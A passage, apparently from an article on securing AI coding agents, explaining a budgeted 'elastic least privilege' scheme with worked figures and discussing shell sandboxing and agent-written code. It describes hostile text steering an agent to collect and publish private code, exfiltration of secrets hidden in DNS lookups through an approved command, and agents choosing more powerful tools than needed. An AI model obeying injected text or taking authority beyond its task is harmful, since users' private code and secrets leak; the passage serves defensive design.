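A software agent's tasks vary much more. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that uses a common type of GitHub access token. To summarise the open issues in one project, the assistant needs two read-only tools, but the token gives it about 40, 16 of which can make changes, and they work in every project the user can access. A narrower token would be safer for the summary, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires changing code.

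Their proposal, elastic least privilege, has the agent borrow extra authority for a limited time and pay for it from a budget. Reading counts as 1 and writing as 3. The system multiplies these by a factor that depends on how many of three risky conditions are present in the session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or make changes. If φ is the share of the three that are present, the factor is

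s = 1 / (1 − φ).

This gives 1.5 for one condition and 3 for two. The system always refuses a request that would bring all three together.

Suppose the assistant has already read public comments, which are untrusted, and now has to repair the build of a public project. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Permission to write adds the second condition, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute. If the assistant reads for six minutes before asking to write, then returns both permissions after another six, it uses 93 units, including extra units for the repeated request. Taking both permissions at the start and holding them for 20 minutes would use 240.

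In a second example, hostile text leads the assistant to collect the user's private code and try to publish it. The assistant gains access to eight private projects for 11 to 18 minutes each before the budget runs out, but the system blocks every attempt to publish. The same rule would stop a developer with a good reason to move private code into a public project, unless the owner makes an exception.

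Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the design and have not tested whether real agents would try to save their budget. Agents don't seem naturally inclined to limit the authority they use. In a study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Least privilege is harder to apply to a shell because even a simple command can have unexpected effects. Claude Code once allowed a network-testing command to run without approval. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that hostile text could get the agent to send secrets out of the computer with this command, hidden in the domain name it looked up. Lists of safe commands are therefore unreliable, and limiting which files and networks the whole sandbox can reach is more practical. Within those limits, the agent keeps the broad authority it needs for unforeseen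 tasks.

The code an agent writes also leaves the sandbox. If the code is harmful, somebody may later run it on a company server with far more authority than the agent had. No mediator blocks the agent from writing it, because the agent is only editing a file it is supposed to edit. Containment can require a review before the code goes into use, but that only helps if the reviewer finds the problem.
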